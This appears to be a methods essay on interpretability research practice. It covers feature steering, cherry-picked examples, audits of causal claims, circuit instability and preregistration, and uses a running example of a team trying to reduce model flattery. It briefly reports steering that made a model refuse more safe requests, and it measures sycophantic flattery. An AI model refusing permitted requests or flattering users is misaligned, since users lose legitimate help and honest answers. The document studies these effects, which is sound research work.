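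To find out how common this was, the researchers collected sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the sentences furthest along a random direction in the model's activations, or sentences drawn at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
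|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators weren't imagining most of the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. The pattern also changes between datasets, because each dataset occupies its own region. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

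They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The flattery team has a similar reason to take examples from several kinds of prompt. If every printed pair is about a poem, readers can't tell whether the edit affects flattery in general or only the way the model discusses poetry.

### The examples that introduced feature steering

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few active features out of a very large set. They then clamped some features to unusually high or low values and showed what the model wrote:

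- With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.
- With a feature for errors in computer code at three times its highest value, the model invented an error message for correct code.
- With a feature for addition at five times its highest value, the model answered that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would output 3.

The two code examples each show one normal output and one steered output, with no rate for either condition. They are still informative, because an unedited model presumably almost never claims to be a bridge or misreads such a simple program. The example in which raising a feature for transit infrastructure made the model mention a bridge is weaker, because an unedited model might also mention bridges fairly often.

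Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations, said these weren't representative, and aimed only to show that interpretable features exist. Their examples are enough to show that. But they also call steering "remarkably effective at modifying model outputs in specific, interpretable ways," which a reader could take to mean that steering works for most features. Supporting that claim would require steering a random sample of features.

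They did use larger samples to study what activates features. Another Claude model scored about 1,000 activations of each main example feature for how well the text matched the feature's description. It also helped compare 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features were more interpretable on average. These numbers support claims about when features are active, but they don't measure the effects of steering with those features.

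Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether steering reliably changed behavior on quantitative tests, "rather than a few qualitative examples." The researchers tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, with ten samples per question. Steering often had the effect that a feature's label suggested. For example, raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the rate of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points.

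It also had effects that the labels didn't predict. The same feature raised the rate of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased a measure of age bias by 13%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell sharply at strong settings. A few outputs about abortion would have shown the intended effect but none of these others. The 29 features were again chosen deliberately from millions, and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results don't show how often steering works for a typical feature in free text.

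*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, Phi-3 Mini. Steering towards refusal made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

### Audits of claims and evidence

Two recent audits asked whether interpretability papers claim more than their methods can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They sorted both the evidence and the wording of each claim into three levels:

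1. **Association:** an internal pattern goes together with a behavior.
2. **Intervention:** changing the pattern changes the behavior, on average over some prompts.
3. **Counterfactual:** in one particular case, changing the pattern would have changed the output.

The auditors counted a potential gap whenever a claim's wording was at a higher level than its evidence. Steering experiments provide evidence at the intervention level, which is enough for the flattery team to write that adding its vector lowered the flattery rate. Writing that the vector "encodes" flattery would count as a potential gap, because the auditors assigned words such as "encodes" and "represents" to the highest level.

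By this measure, 53.5% of claims had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so the need to be brief doesn't explain the gaps. Papers on finding circuits, the sets of components or connections responsible for a behavior, had gaps in 64% of their claims on average, compared with 35% for applied papers.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims using a written set of rules. Seven language models, including Opus, then classified the same claims separately. Their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods rather than at random, so the interval may not apply to the field as a whole.

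The rate also depends on how the audit interprets common terms. Many researchers write "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can read the information from the model's activations. Excluding the gaps that rested only on conventional wording lowered the rate to 47%. The audit also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes." The rate measures how often a reader could take a claim too far, so Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

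Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold before a result can support a particular causal explanation. For example, switching off a component shows that it is necessary for a behavior only if no other component was disturbed. The researchers picked the papers to cover four research areas, and one person coded them.

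None of the ten papers had a section listing such assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, presented a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as support for a causal explanation without stating what else had to be true. Three others did this partly. The remaining two, which kept the measure of success separate from the causal explanation, were mainly about flaws in existing methods.

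Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, who again found no dedicated section on assumptions. That result means little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers gave a measure of success in place of stated assumptions. The coders' agreement on this question was only 0.43 on a similar scale. Lin and Liu say their samples can't establish how common the problem is.

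The two audits show that strong causal wording often goes beyond the evidence, which gives readers more reason to ask how researchers chose a paper's examples. Neither audit counted how often researchers choose flattering ones.

### Findings that change when the data are resampled

A result from one set of prompts can mislead even if nobody selected it for being impressive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change when researchers repeat their search for them on slightly different data. They used GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models on three simple tasks, including subject-verb agreement.

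For each model and task, researchers made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each one. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561, which is about what two circuits of 20 connections each would score if they shared 14.

Circuits were more stable when the datasets were newly generated (average index 0.790) or the prompts were reworded (0.799). The new datasets are closer to what another research team would use, so the earlier, lower figure may exaggerate how much two teams would disagree.

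The choice of method could matter more than the data. For one Llama model on a task about comparing years, two versions of the search found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%. A paper that presented either circuit alone could make it look like the only explanation.

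Part of the instability comes from real differences between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a faster approximation that many researchers use, it was often larger than the average. The edit's effect in the flattery example varies even more, with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of −6. The effect on a single prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the average, even if the team measures that effect perfectly.

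Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They didn't study steering, but the flattery team could apply the same idea by resampling the examples behind its steering vector, rebuilding the vector several times, and checking whether each version reduces flattery by a similar amount. Otherwise, its result might hold only for the one vector it happened to build.

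### What reading the replies reveals

Researchers should still read individual replies, because a score can miss obvious failures. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered models given conflicting instructions by the system and the user. An automatic check recorded whether the reply followed a particular instruction. One strongly steered reply passed the check, but steering had distorted its meaning by forcing it into the future tense. In another, the model began with "Hello," as the system required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation before answering anyway. Because of such cases, the researchers adopted a stricter score and inspected high-scoring settings by hand.

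*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) prints pairs of replies that show changes in style and reasoning. In one pair, the model was asked whether it would make a certain statement. The unsteered model explained its answer, while the steered model only said that it would, and the score for depth of reasoning fell from 2 to 0. A test that recorded only yes or no would have missed this change.

These examples prove that the failures happen, and they suggest what to measure next. If the flattery team notices that several edited replies are curt, it can define curtness, score it in both arms, and estimate the difference on new prompts. It needs new prompts because the replies that suggested the idea may be curt by chance.

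### Choosing and presenting examples

The simplest remedy is to choose examples by a rule that doesn't depend on their content. The team could number the prompts before sampling and print the pairs for prompts 1, 21, 41 and so on, up to 181. In the running example, these ten pairs would on average include about two where flattery disappears, one where it appears and seven where both replies get the same score. There is a 13% chance that none of them would show flattery disappearing. The examples would look unimpressive because a six-point drop is hard to notice in ten pairs of replies.

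If the team wants to be sure of showing every kind of outcome, it can sort the pairs first and then draw at random within each group:

| Kind of pair | Number out of 200 | Pairs to print |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery disappears | 36 | 2 |
| Flattery appears | 24 | 2 |
| Both replies flatter | 24 | 2 |
| Neither reply flatters | 116 | 2 |

The counts should appear beside the examples. A pair is much more informative with a caption such as "One of 36 pairs where flattery disappeared; it appeared in 24 others." Any broken replies should form another group with its own count and examples.

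To get a realistic sense of how visible the effect is, the team can also show readers the pairs without saying which reply came from the edited model. A reader who guesses that the less flattering reply is the edited one would be right on 36 of the 60 pairs that differ and on about half of the other 140, for a total of about 106 out of 200, or 53%.

Releasing every reply lets others check how the examples were chosen and look for problems the team missed. With 400 replies, this takes almost no effort. The release should include the prompts, settings, random seeds and scores, along with any replies excluded from the analysis.

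Some studies already follow parts of this advice. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, print outputs at different steering strengths, including zero, alongside the measured results. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows texts that strongly activate each feature and links to a larger random sample, but it doesn't do the same for steered outputs. In the work on counterfactual texts described earlier, Ravfogel and colleagues print randomly chosen examples.

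In *The Model Organism Lottery*, a language model acting as an investigator received all 240 replies from each round of steering instead of a selection. The researchers also ran a control with only the unsteered replies. This control matters because an investigator might work out the right answer from ordinary text and credit the steering. Since the control had half as many replies, they added another version with half of the steered and half of the unsteered replies, so that the amount of text couldn't explain a difference.

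### Fixing predictions before sampling

Even when researchers choose examples fairly, they can still pick a favorable claim after seeing the results. If an edit fails to reduce flattery, they might instead report that replies became more balanced or less enthusiastic. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers record their predictions and analysis plan before the data exist. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that readers can't distinguish a single qualitative claim about a model's internals from a story fitted to noise. Setting a numerical threshold in advance makes clear which results would count against the claim.

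*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists what a plan for a language-model experiment should contain: the prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for handling invalid outputs, a formula for the outcome and a rule for choosing the model. The flattery team's plan should also fix the steering vector, layer and strength, the judge model and its instructions, the number of samples, and the rule for choosing examples. The team could then predict a drop of at least three points and state which confidence interval would count as support.

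Preregistration offers less protection here because generating text is so quick that a team could run the whole experiment in an afternoon, keep the results to itself and then register a "prediction." The paper's solution is to register a test on a model that nobody has released yet. A steering vector made for one model generally won't work on another, so the flattery team would have to register its recipe for building the vector and apply that recipe to the new model.

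Several interpretability studies from 2026 fixed their predictions in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), about sign errors in mathematics, set six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each before computing any results on held-out data. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) committed its plans to a public repository and recorded later changes as dated amendments, so readers can separate predictions from discoveries. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. These few chosen examples prove that some researchers preregister their predictions, but no count of how many do so seems to exist.

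"Pre-registered" can mean different things. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, it means that the researchers saved dated files in their own records. They state that no outside registry was involved, so readers have to trust the dates. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers registered one of their studies on OSF, a public registry, with a rule that any recorded departure from the plan would make every claim "descriptive only." One departure occurred, and they followed the rule.

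A registered threshold is useful only if the result could miss it. McCann set four thresholds, but admits that three were certain to be met, apart from small numerical errors, when the tests compared a small model with a description built from its own weights. In that comparison, only the fourth test could really have failed, and it did, with a mismatch 1.74 times the allowed limit.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows both the benefits and the limits of planning ahead. It compares the steering strength needed in ordinary chat with the strength needed when a model works as an agent using tools. The largest apparent increase came from a model whose agent outputs had collapsed at high strength. A screening rule fixed in advance excluded that result, and a second way of estimating the same shift gave the opposite sign. But the paper also reports that Pinto's registered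 method for predicting the shifts failed on new data.

But when Pinto audited the plan itself, the code could not produce some of the registered outcomes, and one planned comparison with random directions had never run. The flattery team could catch such mistakes before registering by running its full analysis on three sets of invented scores, one with a large drop in flattery, one with no change and one with many broken replies. Each set should lead to the conclusion the plan assigns to it.
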